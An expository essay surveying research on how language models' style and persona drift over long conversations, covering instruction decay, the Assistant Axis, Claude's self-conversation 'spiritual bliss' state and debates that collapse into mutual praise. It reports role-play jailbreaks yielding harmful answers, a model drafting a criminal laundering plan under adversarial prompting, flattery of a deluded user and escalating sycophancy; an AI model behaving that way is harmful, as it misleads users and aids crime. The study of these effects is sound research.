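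A terse user may have little effect because the model's own replies make up nearly all of the transcript, which leaves the model very little of the user's style to imitate.

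## How early instructions and the assistant character weaken

A request such as "be brief and plain" may be four words in a conversation of several thousand. If it gradually stops affecting the replies, a model that tends towards ornate prose will start writing that way again, as GPT-4o reportedly did after a user told it to be objective. The assistant character, the helpful, even-tempered persona that a model learns in post-training, also restrains its style. That restraint could weaken too, because some conversations move models away from the persona.

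### An instruction that is still there but no longer works

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether chatbots keep following an instruction given at the start of a conversation. They gave two copies of a model different system prompts and had them talk for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to reply only in French and the other to respond to everything with joy.

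Afterwards, the researchers went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a fixed question, such as what the model does in London as a tourist. The copy under test answered it, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by how likely it was to be in French. The test's 100 instructions also covered characters to play, answer formats and facts to remember.

On average over 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less, with a significant drop within the eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen. GPT-3.5 did better, but its adherence still fell by about 10%.

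Several mechanisms already described could contribute to this. A French-speaking copy that starts to sound joyful is accommodating its partner. Once one reply has slipped into English, the model can copy it in later replies. Li and colleagues also ran conversations in which the partner had no system prompt, and they conclude that the partner's instructions don't account for the drift, but this check doesn't rule out copying.

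### Where the attention goes

Li and colleagues suspect that the model pays less attention to the instruction as the conversation goes on. When a transformer computes the next token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. The instruction's share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the instruction and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the text is $t$ tokens long. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 20-token instruction would get 20% after 100 tokens and 2% after 1,000, and its share would shrink with every word.

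The measured share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between one reply and the next. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer, in which the tokens the chatbot generates have internal representations close to those of the tokens already in the context. A user's message can introduce quite different tokens, which compete with the instruction for attention. On this account, writing a long reply does little to weaken an instruction, and most of the weakening comes from the user's messages.

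The evidence for this is fairly thin. The published plot covers one attention head in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, over 12 conversations, whereas the main drift test used the 70-billion-parameter version. The proof leaves out large parts of a real transformer, and part of it treats the user's tokens as random. Li and colleagues say that they observed falling attention and drift together, and that the causal link is a hypothesis.

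They also compared the smaller Llama before and after training on human feedback. The trained version gave the system prompt a larger share, though that share still fell as the conversation went on. Post-training may therefore have reduced the problem in later models. Both chatbots in the drift test date from 2023, so the size of the effect could be quite different now. But restating the goal still helped Llama 3.1 somewhat in experiments by Dongre and colleagues.

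### Forcing the model to look back

If instructions weaken because they lose attention, one solution is to increase their share of it. Li and colleagues propose a method called split-softmax, which raises the instruction's share of attention to a power $k$ between 0 and 1 and scales down the weight on everything else so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and 1% becomes 10%. The method needs no retraining, but only someone who can change the model's internal calculations can use it.

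As the researchers strengthened the intervention, the model followed the instruction better but became less accurate on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, which they had put into the middle of the conversations. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages led to a similar tradeoff, as did running the model with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference.

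For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax generally did as well as the other two methods or better. It worked better early in a conversation, while repetition worked better in later rounds but also filled up the context window. The comparison used only five instructions in 20 pairings.

These results don't settle the cause, because making a model attend more to an instruction should strengthen the instruction's effect no matter what had weakened it.

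### When the instruction has left the window

In those conversations, the system prompt was in the model's input at every turn. A model can also lose an instruction through truncation, when a chat outgrows the context window and its oldest messages drop out of the input. The model then can't follow that instruction, however its attention works.

Llama 2 had a context window of 4,096 tokens, which a chat with short questions and 300-token replies would fill after about 12 exchanges. Ordinary chats fit easily in the windows of recent models, so truncation of early messages is unlikely to explain drift that a user notices in the tenth or twentieth reply. It is more plausible in very long sessions, or in applications that send the model only the most recent messages to save money.

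Users should see an instruction weaken gradually if attention to it is fading, but disappear between one reply and the next if it has been truncated. A rough test is to ask the model to quote the original request. The model can usually find the request if it is still in the context window, but otherwise may say it is missing or make one up. If the software has replaced the early conversation with a summary, the result depends on whether the summary mentions the request. A summary of the user's task could easily leave out how they wanted the replies written.

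### What a lost instruction does to style

In the loop equation, an instruction to write plainly acts like steady pushback from a user, which lowered the resting point from 0.50 to 0.30 in the earlier example. The resting point rises to 0.40 if the instruction's effect halves, and to 0.50 if the instruction stops working.

The model would have settled there without any instruction. If a user never asked for plain prose, there is no request from them that could weaken, although the provider's system prompt may contain such a request.

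Losing an instruction can also make prose plainer. The copy told to be joyful presumably becomes less exuberant when it stops following its prompt, and a normally terse model told to be warm and expansive should get terser as that instruction weakens. So weakening instructions can explain why a restraint fails, but the direction of the drift afterwards depends on the model's other tendencies and on the transcript.

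An experiment could test whether drift comes mainly from the fading of early instructions. One group of conversations would start with an instruction to write plainly, another with an instruction to write floridly, and a third with no instruction about style. If fading is the main cause, the plain group should become more ornate and the florid group plainer, both approaching the style of the third group, which should not change.

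### A character with few details

The assistant character can't fade in quite the same way, because it comes mainly from the model's parameters. But it may have been vague from the start. In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers asked models to play a character that hardly anyone had described.

The argument is that a model predicts the next word of a document better when it infers what kind of person wrote it. Researchers invented the helpful AI assistant for safety research, so the first assistants had no documents written by such a character to learn from. Post-training made the character helpful and harmless but left much of its personality undefined. The model fills in the rest with patterns from human writing in general and, increasingly, from articles and transcripts about earlier chatbots in its training data.

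Much of this concerns what a model learns before anyone talks to it. Applying it to stylistic drift also requires treating the transcript as text about the assistant. If nothing has settled whether the assistant uses metaphors, a metaphor in its first reply is a clue that it does. In the discussion of *the void*, one commenter compares the model's task to co-writing a dialogue in which you play an alien called a xyzzy. You know a little about its planet but not its favourite video games or how it reacts to teasing, so you make something up and then build on it. A model that did this would become more consistent with its own early choices, as would a model that copied them, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

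Other commenters think the essay underrates training. One, posting as evhub, suggests that descriptions of AI in the early training text shift a model's starting assumptions a little, and that post-training then far outweighs that effect. Another replies that many characters would behave well in training, so good behaviour there doesn't determine which one the model has learned.

A third objection, more directly relevant to drift, is that reinforcement learning may teach a model to assume what kind of reply it will write rather than infer it from the conversation. The commenter's example is a model that steers every story towards a wedding party. Such a model would have a strong baseline style and be unlikely to drift.

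The Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish agree with part of the essay in *Claude Finds God*, an interview. Fish finds it useful to remember that any one conversation shows only a narrow slice of what a model could produce. But he thinks people can take this idea too far, because some of the characters a model plays may be robust enough to count as agents themselves. For him, the important questions are how easily a model slips into a different character and how well the character predicts what the system will do.

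Sam Bowman calls the framing really useful. He says that during training, researchers can watch a model change from something that plays any role it is given into something that seems coherent. He also thinks the essay got some details of Anthropic's position slightly wrong.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) have since set out a version of the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, which credits nostalgebraist among others. They describe the model as an author and the assistant as one of its characters. In this account, training on a single habit can change the whole character, because the model infers what sort of person would have that habit. In one result they discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the 19th century.

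Here a small feature of wording brought a whole persona with it, but this happened through training. Marks and colleagues say that examples in the context can also change a character's traits, often through the same internal representations. They are unsure how complete their account is.

### An early attempt to measure the character

Choi, Hong and colleagues, in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), tried to measure how stable such characters are. They had pairs of agents discuss 36 personal questions from a psychology experiment, about topics such as friendship, regrets and their mothers. They ran 20 conversations for each of nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and used psychological questionnaires to see whether the models' answers changed.

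They concluded that larger models drifted more, and that giving a model a persona might not keep it stable. The effect of size is clearer in some of their results than in others. On the 12 personality scales, the two sizes of Qwen 2 had the same number of stable scores, as did the two sizes of Mixtral and the two smaller versions of Llama. Only the largest Llama had a different number from the others in its family.

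The difference may be partly because a model that makes up a human life as it goes along has more room to change. The ten most prominent topics for small open models included two about being an AI, with words such as "digital" and "users". The lists for medium-sized and large models had no such topics. They included a loving mother, a warm childhood and embarrassing memories, so these models had apparently invented human lives to answer the questions.

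These models are now old, and the questionnaires didn't measure prose style. In Hong and colleagues' debate tests, by contrast, large models held an assigned position much better than small ones. Skill at playing characters may make it easier both to keep a role and to take on a new one.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character in models' internal activations. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations outsiders can inspect.

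They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work, for 1,200 answers in total. Another model discarded answers that weren't in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the average of the roles:

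$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

Such a difference exists for any set of roles, so it doesn't by itself show that the direction is important. But Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without reference to the assistant, and found that it was similar to the axis. Bards and ghosts were near one end. Evaluators and consultants were near the other, more businesslike end, and the model's ordinary self was almost at its extreme. The order of the roles was much the same in all three models.

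Other models played users in a test of whether conversations move a model along the axis. The test used 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models drifted slightly in conversations about programming or help with writing, but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

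| Messages followed by replies near the assistant end | Messages followed by replies far from it |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demanding to know what its experience is like |
| Editing and refinement | Asking for a particular author's voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Disclosing emotional distress |

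The content of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. Their analysis didn't include the previous reply's position as a predictor, so it doesn't show how much of that position carries over to the next reply. Users' messages also depend on the conversation so far.

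In one example, however, a model moved back toward the assistant character. A user told Qwen to play a broker who helps people trade on inside information, and its first replies were far from the assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to its usual range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time. If it had only copied its earlier replies, it would have stayed in the role.

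The result about writing help may be the most important for stylistic drift. Editing requests, such as revising a paragraph about a garden shed, keep a model close to its usual character. If the model's praise for the paragraph still grows from one reply to the next, the cause is probably something other than a loss of that character.

### Keeping the model near its usual character

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens if a model can't move far along the axis. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations $h$ at each token as follows:

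$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position on the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Assuming $v$ has a length of 1, if $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3 units toward the assistant. At a position of 7 it does nothing. The researchers set $\tau$ close to the average for ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

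They tested the cap on prompts that give the model a role in order to obtain harmful answers. Without the cap, these prompts worked 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in the two models they tried it on, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The cap also changed how conversations developed. In one conversation without it, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of machine consciousness, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same user messages with the cap in place, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

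None of these tests measured adjectives, metaphors or reply length. They didn't include creative writing, where a cap might suppress ornate prose that the user wants. The three models are smaller than the leading commercial ones and weren't using step-by-step reasoning. The users in the conversations were simulated.

### From the assistant to the oracle

Lu and colleagues linked the axis to ornate prose by changing the models' activations directly. They added a vector that pushed the activations away from the assistant end, then asked the models about themselves. With a strong enough push, the models began to write in a theatrical, mystical style. When told to play a statistician, Gemma normally explained that it was a language model, but after the push it wrote of "the sweet nectar of a bell curve's perfect symmetry".

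This shows that moving a model along the axis can cause florid prose, but not that ordinary conversations move a model far enough to cause it. Some replies in the paper's natural conversations are grand, such as Qwen's line about the new kind of mind, but Lu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate harm, and the users were already talking in those terms.

Leaving the assistant character doesn't always lead to ornate prose. When pushed less strongly away from it, Qwen mostly claimed to be a human professional. Asked its name while playing a debugger, it replied in plain language that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, so distance from the assistant is little help in predicting which character takes over.

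The strong push away from the assistant may produce mystical prose partly because of the list of roles. The axis points away from the average of 275 characters, which include oracles, bards and ghosts as well as accountants. A list of only ordinary occupations might have led to a different style. But when the researchers pushed two models without instruction tuning towards the assistant, the models described their purpose in spiritual or religious terms less often. So some of the contrast between the assistant and the mystic seems to come from the original training text.

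In the printed examples, at least four of Llama's theatrical answers mention a "tapestry", a word that GPT-4o overuses in its ordinary writing. Qwen, playing a nutritionist, calls itself Dr. Elara Quinn, and Elara is a stock name in stories by language models. A few selected answers can't establish where these habits come from, but they suggest that a model pushed out of its usual character still uses some of the stock words and names found in chatbots' ordinary prose.

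## Models talking to copies of themselves or working alone

Lu and colleagues got models to write mystical prose by altering their activations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4 wrote similar prose without this intervention, after talking to each other for long enough. In such a conversation, software passes each copy's message to the other as if a user had written it. Nobody complains about the prose or returns the conversation to a task, so the mechanisms that heighten the tone can act together with little opposition.

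### Two copies of Claude Opus 4

For the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely, and their language became poetic and spiritual. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, and the copies commonly used Sanskrit and emoji or sent blank messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, a pattern that conversations settle into from different starting points. The company says it didn't train the model to behave this way.

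The 90 to 100% figure covers only the talk about consciousness. For the spiritual ending, the card gives no figure, only the word "most". *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post on possible explanations, puts the rate of such endings at about 100%, which is more than the card supports.

In a conversation that the card presents as typical, the prose grows more florid and then shrinks to almost nothing. One copy opens by saying it is interesting to be connected with another AI model. Halfway through, it writes that its partner's description "brings tears to metaphorical eyes". Near the end, the copies exchange "Namaste" and folded-hands emoji, and one message is just the words "Perfect stillness" in brackets.

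Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54, and each appeared in at least 99% of the conversations. The absolute terms "every", "always", "never" and "perfect" averaged 215 uses combined. The card gives no counts for ordinary conversations and doesn't compare early turns with late ones, so we can't tell from these figures whether the models exaggerated more than usual or did so more as the conversations went on.

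The emoji averages are less representative of a typical conversation. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the about 3,000 total uses came from a single conversation, and five in six conversations contained none.

In some experiments, the copies could end the conversation at any time. They typically did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not yet moved on to spiritual themes.

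### The same test on newer models

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares several Claude models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns each with a copy of itself, starting from variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations | Average emoji per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% | 1,306 |
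| Opus 4.5 | Spiritual bliss | 0% | 0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% | – |
| Mythos Preview | Circular talk about how to end | 55% | 37 |

A bliss ending here is a long run of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. No model from the 4.5 generation onwards produced one. The 32% for Opus 4.1 probably understates how many of its conversations passed through such a phase, because the comparison classified conversations by how they ended, and some older models' conversations ended in exchanges of blank space.

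Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Part of that drop may come from the choice of categories, because half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on "uncertainty", which mostly meant uncertainty about its own experience.

One of its conversations begins with one copy cheerfully greeting the other and asking what it is drawn to. The copies then discuss whether their doubts are genuine or performed, write a sonnet together, and try to say goodbye. One promises to let the next symbol be the last word, the other thanks it for "a real gift", and the first replies with a turtle emoji. More emoji and farewells follow.

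Anthropic observed the same lack of direction across models. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, but its structure faded within a few turns. The copies then either signalled that the conversation should stop or fell into repetitive loops. The company is unsure whether to call the differences between models personalities or just trained stylistic habits.

The comparison is strong evidence that a model doesn't inevitably grow more extravagant when it reads its own output. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 had the same number of turns and the same kind of prompt, yet one averaged thousands of times as many emoji as the other. Something in training must account for most of that gap, but the card doesn't identify it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on self-conversations.

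### A user who only says "hi"

Anthropic also tested what happens when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". In informal tests of earlier models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop answering and then replied "[No response]", Opus 4 gave a fun fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

Mythos Preview was the first model the company tested this way at scale. For about seven turns, its replies were confused and commented on the repetition. It then settled on some form of entertainment, such as a story or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns, often building to a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi".

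One conversation developed a cast that included two ducks, a burning candle and a shelf of prime numbers with names such as Gerald and Maureen. The candle went out in a tearful hundredth instalment. In another conversation, the model announced a haiku for turn 15, a screenplay for turn 20 and "Transcendence" for turn 50. These descriptions come from the model's own summaries.

The test removes most of what a user could contribute to the escalation. The messages contain no praise to return and no claims to agree with, and a model that imitated them would reply with one word. The elaboration must therefore come mainly from the model's training and its own earlier replies. The model may also have written the exchange like a serial story, in which the stakes normally rise, with the running count supplying milestones. If so, it was continuing a trend in its transcript as well as copying phrases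 from it.

A user who keeps writing "hi" might also seem to be enjoying the replies, which would be a mild form of approval, and some replies asked for another "hi". The card doesn't say how many conversations there were or how long the replies were at each turn. An ordinary chat is quite different, because each new question gives the model something else to write about.

### Debates that turn into thank-you notes

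In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Ting-Wen Ko and Jonas Geiping had models debate 20 subjects, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. They told one side to support a position and the other to oppose it. In some debates both sides were copies of one model, and in others they were different models. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each message for traits such as agreement and flattery.

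The debates became steadily friendlier. From the first three turns to the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. Hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prose with fewer hedges usually sounds more emphatic, so the drop in hedging could be read as growing exaggeration across models.

The scores for individual models are less uniform. In the table, "force" means how directly and confidently a message commits to its claims.

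| Model | Flattery, early | Flattery, late | Force, early | Force, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Five of the six models started with almost the same amount of flattery. It then rose in three models and fell in the others, so long conversations don't change every model in the same way. Force fell in four models even though hedges were disappearing, probably because a message such as "Thank you for your kind words" makes no claim to hedge or to state forcefully. Social talk without any argument grew from under 2% of GPT-4o mini's messages to about half.

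A debate on school uniforms between GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite shows how this happens. Gemini opened with mild appreciation for a thoughtful point. GPT-4o mini returned the compliment, and soon each message was mostly praise for the previous one. Later, Gemini repeatedly called its partner's thoughtfulness and dedication "truly inspiring", and GPT-4o mini replied in the same form. Agreement, imitation and copying all seem to contribute, but the transcript doesn't show how much each one does.

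Other models developed different mannerisms. When Nemotron debated violent video games with itself, it ended up repeating slogans, including one about a sentence it would "carry forward like a compass". In conversations of only ten turns, Claude Opus 4.5 went from refining its position to sending messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." This resembles the quiet end of the bliss state, although Anthropic recorded no bliss endings for that model. Anthropic used different prompts, and it might not have classified a calm message without capitals or emoji as bliss.

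### A shrinking vocabulary and separate destinations

Ko and Geiping measured vocabulary diversity with the entropy of the words in each message:

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log p_w$$

Here $p_w$ is the share of the message's words that are $w$. A message that keeps using the same few words has low entropy. The average entropy fell throughout the debates. Overlap between consecutive messages, on a scale from 0 to 1, levelled off between about 0.67 and 0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but reached only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

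Entropy also depends on message length. A ten-word message can have an entropy of at most 3.3 bits and a hundred-word message 6.6, so shorter messages would lower the average even if the models' choice of words stayed just as varied. The rise in overlap is therefore better evidence of repetition.

To see where the debates ended up, the researchers turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average for its topic. The models' messages started close together and moved apart. Ko and Geiping conclude that each model has its own end region, partly because every model scored above 1 on this measure:

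$$S(A) = \frac{\text{average squared distance between the endpoints of } A \text{ and } B}{\text{average squared distance of } A\text{'s endpoints from their centre}}$$

$B$ is the model whose endpoints are closest to $A$'s. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. No score can be below 1, because the numerator is the spread of $A$'s endpoints plus the spread of $B$'s plus the squared distance between their centres, and the denominator is the spread of $A$'s endpoints alone. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2.

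Other results in the paper give better support. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.07 when the endpoints were grouped by model and −0.03 when they were grouped by topic. A score of 0.07 means the groups overlap heavily, but fewer than one in a thousand random relabellings scored as high. The models also drifted apart when both sides had neutral roles, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated. So where a conversation ends does seem to depend on the model, though each model's region is broad.

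### Which partner changes more

When two different models debate, one can change the other's style. For each model, Ko and Geiping measured how far its endpoint moved from where it ends up with a copy of itself towards where its partner does:

$$\alpha = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' endpoints in debates with copies of themselves, and $m_A$ is model $A$'s endpoint when it debates $B$. A value of 0 means that $A$ doesn't move towards $B$, and 1 means that it moves the whole way.

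Claude Haiku moved the least, 0.27 on average, and each of its five partners moved toward it more than it moved toward them. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, at 0.67, but it had only one partner. Some of this movement is probably regression to the mean, since a model's endpoint with its own copy may by chance be unusually far from the partner's. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the values themselves.

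Models also picked up specific habits from their partners. Those paired with Claude Haiku used more boldface and commented more on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began making similar comments. Flattery spread mostly from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen.

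The models' stated opinions didn't become more extreme as their tone became more effusive. After every turn, each model rated its agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen mostly moved towards the middle when they debated other models, whichever side they had started on. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it, while Grok kept its strong position. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level of agreement and didn't become steadily more extreme.

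### Does a slight bias explain the bliss?

Scott Alexander proposes an explanation for the bliss state in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He suggests that training Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious led it to play the sort of character who has those traits, someone he describes as "kind of a hippie". Such a character leans slightly towards talk of consciousness and bliss. The bias is too small to show in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it accumulates when two copies build on each other's messages with nothing else to discuss.

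A model's style should drift further when it talks to a copy of itself than when it talks to a person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes at 0.9 times the emphasis of the message it answers, plus a fixed extra amount $b$. If a user always answers at half the model's emphasis, the model's replies level off at $b/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.5)$, or about $1.8b$. A copy follows the same rule as the model, so the conversation levels off at $b/(1-0.9) = 10b$. A bias that a person would barely notice when talking to the model could therefore become obvious when two copies talk to each other.

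Bowman and Fish, who both worked on the experiments, also discussed this explanation in *Claude Finds God*, and Bowman thinks it is about right. In his view, fine-tuning teaches models to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted, and doing that 50 times in a row leads to "mantras and spiral emojis". He adds that a prompt can steer the copies to another subject, but they tend to reach a natural stopping point, thank each other for the discussion and then move into the bliss state.

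Fish isn't surprised that self-conversations go to some extreme, but he is surprised that Claude so consistently went to a spiritual one. He suggests that the spiritual tendency may have been a little stronger than others. He and Bowman had both expected the behaviour to need more prompting. Bowman had even tried to steer conversations towards the dark prophecies that people had posted from other experiments with Claude, and got almost none. That is some evidence that the spiritual turn came from the model rather than the wording of the prompt.

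A weakness of Alexander's account is that it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. If a model's conversations ended in arguments about maths, someone could explain this by proposing a slight bias towards maths. A proper test would measure a model's biases in single replies and use them to predict where its conversations will end. Nobody appears to have done this for the bliss state.

The debates allow a rough version of that test. In the first few turns, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than the other five models did, though such comments made up only 6.5% of its messages. By the last turns they made up 48%, still the highest share by far, as the hypothesis predicts. But Nemotron, which flattered the most at the start, flattered less as the debates went on. An early lead doesn't reliably grow, so the hypothesis is incomplete without an explanation of why some biases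 accumulate and others fade.

### Why the conversations go quiet

Bowman described conversations that went from manic to peaceful and then to many nearly empty turns, with perhaps a single candle emoji. Clara Collier, who took part in the interview, argued that the feedback explanation doesn't fit this pattern, because if each copy exaggerates what the other wrote, the conversation should become more and more manic instead of winding down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation doesn't work. He said it also fails earlier in the conversations, since it would predict ever deeper philosophy, but they change character several times. He described the pattern more fully but didn't explain it.

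One possible answer is that each turn amplifies some trait other than energy or length. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* proposes that each turn might make the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more certain or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" has several of these properties, and there is little to add to it. The decline of rebuttals and hedges in the debates is consistent with the idea. But the post offers the four properties only as candidates and measures none of them, so a reader could easily choose whichever best fits the way a conversation ended.

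A related answer is that models are trained to predict text, and a conversation gets easier to predict as it repeats itself. On this account, entropy, the uncertainty about each next token, keeps falling until there is nothing new to write and the conversation naturally ends in silence.

The debates offer limited support for this. Their vocabulary shrank and their overlap grew, but those measures describe the text, and nobody appears to have published a model's token-by-token uncertainty during a self-conversation. Low entropy also predicts repetition more clearly than silence. GPT-4.1 nano ended with near-identical paraphrases about responsible students, and Nemotron repeated its slogans word for word, yet both kept writing. The conversation with 2,725 spirals was also highly predictable in places, but it didn't go quiet. Finally, training a model to predict existing text doesn't teach it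 to write the most predictable text.

The experiment's design suggests a simpler explanation. The software required a message every turn for 30 turns, even if the conversation had finished. Claude Opus 4 stopped after about seven turns when it was allowed to. Otherwise, each goodbye led to another, and a blank message or an emoji is about the shortest possible reply. This explanation fits well with Mythos Preview's circular discussions of how to end and the single-emoji exchanges of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

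That would make the silence a separate process from the escalation before it. Warmth could build up while the copies still have something to discuss, and the messages could then shrink once they run out. This answers Collier's objection and still leaves room for amplification. But running out of things to discuss doesn't explain why Opus 4 used Sanskrit and wrote about cosmic unity before it fell silent. An experiment could give the copies a new subject every few turns. If the messages shrink because the conversation is over, a new subject should keep them from shrinking, while any growth in warmth might continue.

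*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* also considers two less mechanical explanations. One is that the models prefer bliss and steer towards it. A commenter supports this by pointing out that Claude described the transcripts in glowing terms when Anthropic showed them to it. The post's author replies that calling a state joyful isn't the same as steering towards it, and doubts that Claude has much insight into its own workings. Copies that could end the conversation did so before the bliss began, which also counts against a preference. The other explanation is that models fall back on spiritual language when they reach some limit, such as confusion between two identical speakers. Neither the post nor the card describes an experiment that tests this.

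### Models at work

Giving a model a task reduces this kind of drift but doesn't always prevent it. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of its automated behavioural evaluations, in which another model played the user and gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles. In one evaluation, the other model tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and Opus 4 began with a numbered plan for a criminal network that included cryptocurrency laundering. Later it wrote of the "profound beauty" of understanding the system and ended with short lines of Buddhist verse.

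The 13% rate is lower than in free conversation, where most exchanges reached spiritual themes within 30 turns, but it shows that the pattern doesn't require two copies with nothing to do. It isn't a good estimate of the rate in ordinary work, because chatbots rarely spend 50 turns with an automated partner, and the evaluations included harmful requests that few users would make.

Models that coordinate other models can drift towards urgency instead of bliss. Some Anthropic staff thought Mythos Preview seemed "disrespectful" when it assigned work to subagents, the copies or other models that carry out parts of a task. Its instructions could sound dismissive or like shouting. While repairing a faulty system of subagents, it described one that had crashed as having "died", and it later warned another that "speed matters — you might die".

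When asked to review these messages, the model wrote that they had been accurate but that "the emotional register is off", and that its warning had probably set off the problem. Programmers routinely say that a process has died, so the escalation may have started with an ordinary technical phrase that the model then reused in a more literal sense. This is a plausible case of copying followed by amplification, but it is one anecdote, and the model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The company suggests another explanation, that curt commands may be an efficient way to direct subagents.

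The private reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also become hard to follow. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. This compares releases, so it doesn't show that reasoning gets denser during a task. The difference is consistent with Clark and colleagues' suggestion that training on automatically checked tasks favours compressed prose.

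## What reduces the drift

Users and developers can try to reduce drift by changing the transcript or instructions given to the model, the way software picks each word, or the model itself. Researchers have tested shortened transcripts, reminders and edited models over several turns, but word bans and length rewards mostly on single replies. None of these tests counted adjectives or metaphors from turn to turn, so there is only indirect evidence that any remedy keeps prose plain.

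### Starting a new conversation

Starting a new conversation removes all earlier replies from the model's input, so the model has none to copy. It returns to its baseline style, unless a stored profile carries something over. It doesn't become plainer than its baseline, and the drift can start again.

Starting a new chat discards information from the earlier conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* measured the effect of losing that information on 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Four models answered users' later messages with and without the earlier conversation, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Answers without any history were clearly worse. But about 36% of users' messages made sense on their own, so users could have asked those in a new chat with little loss.

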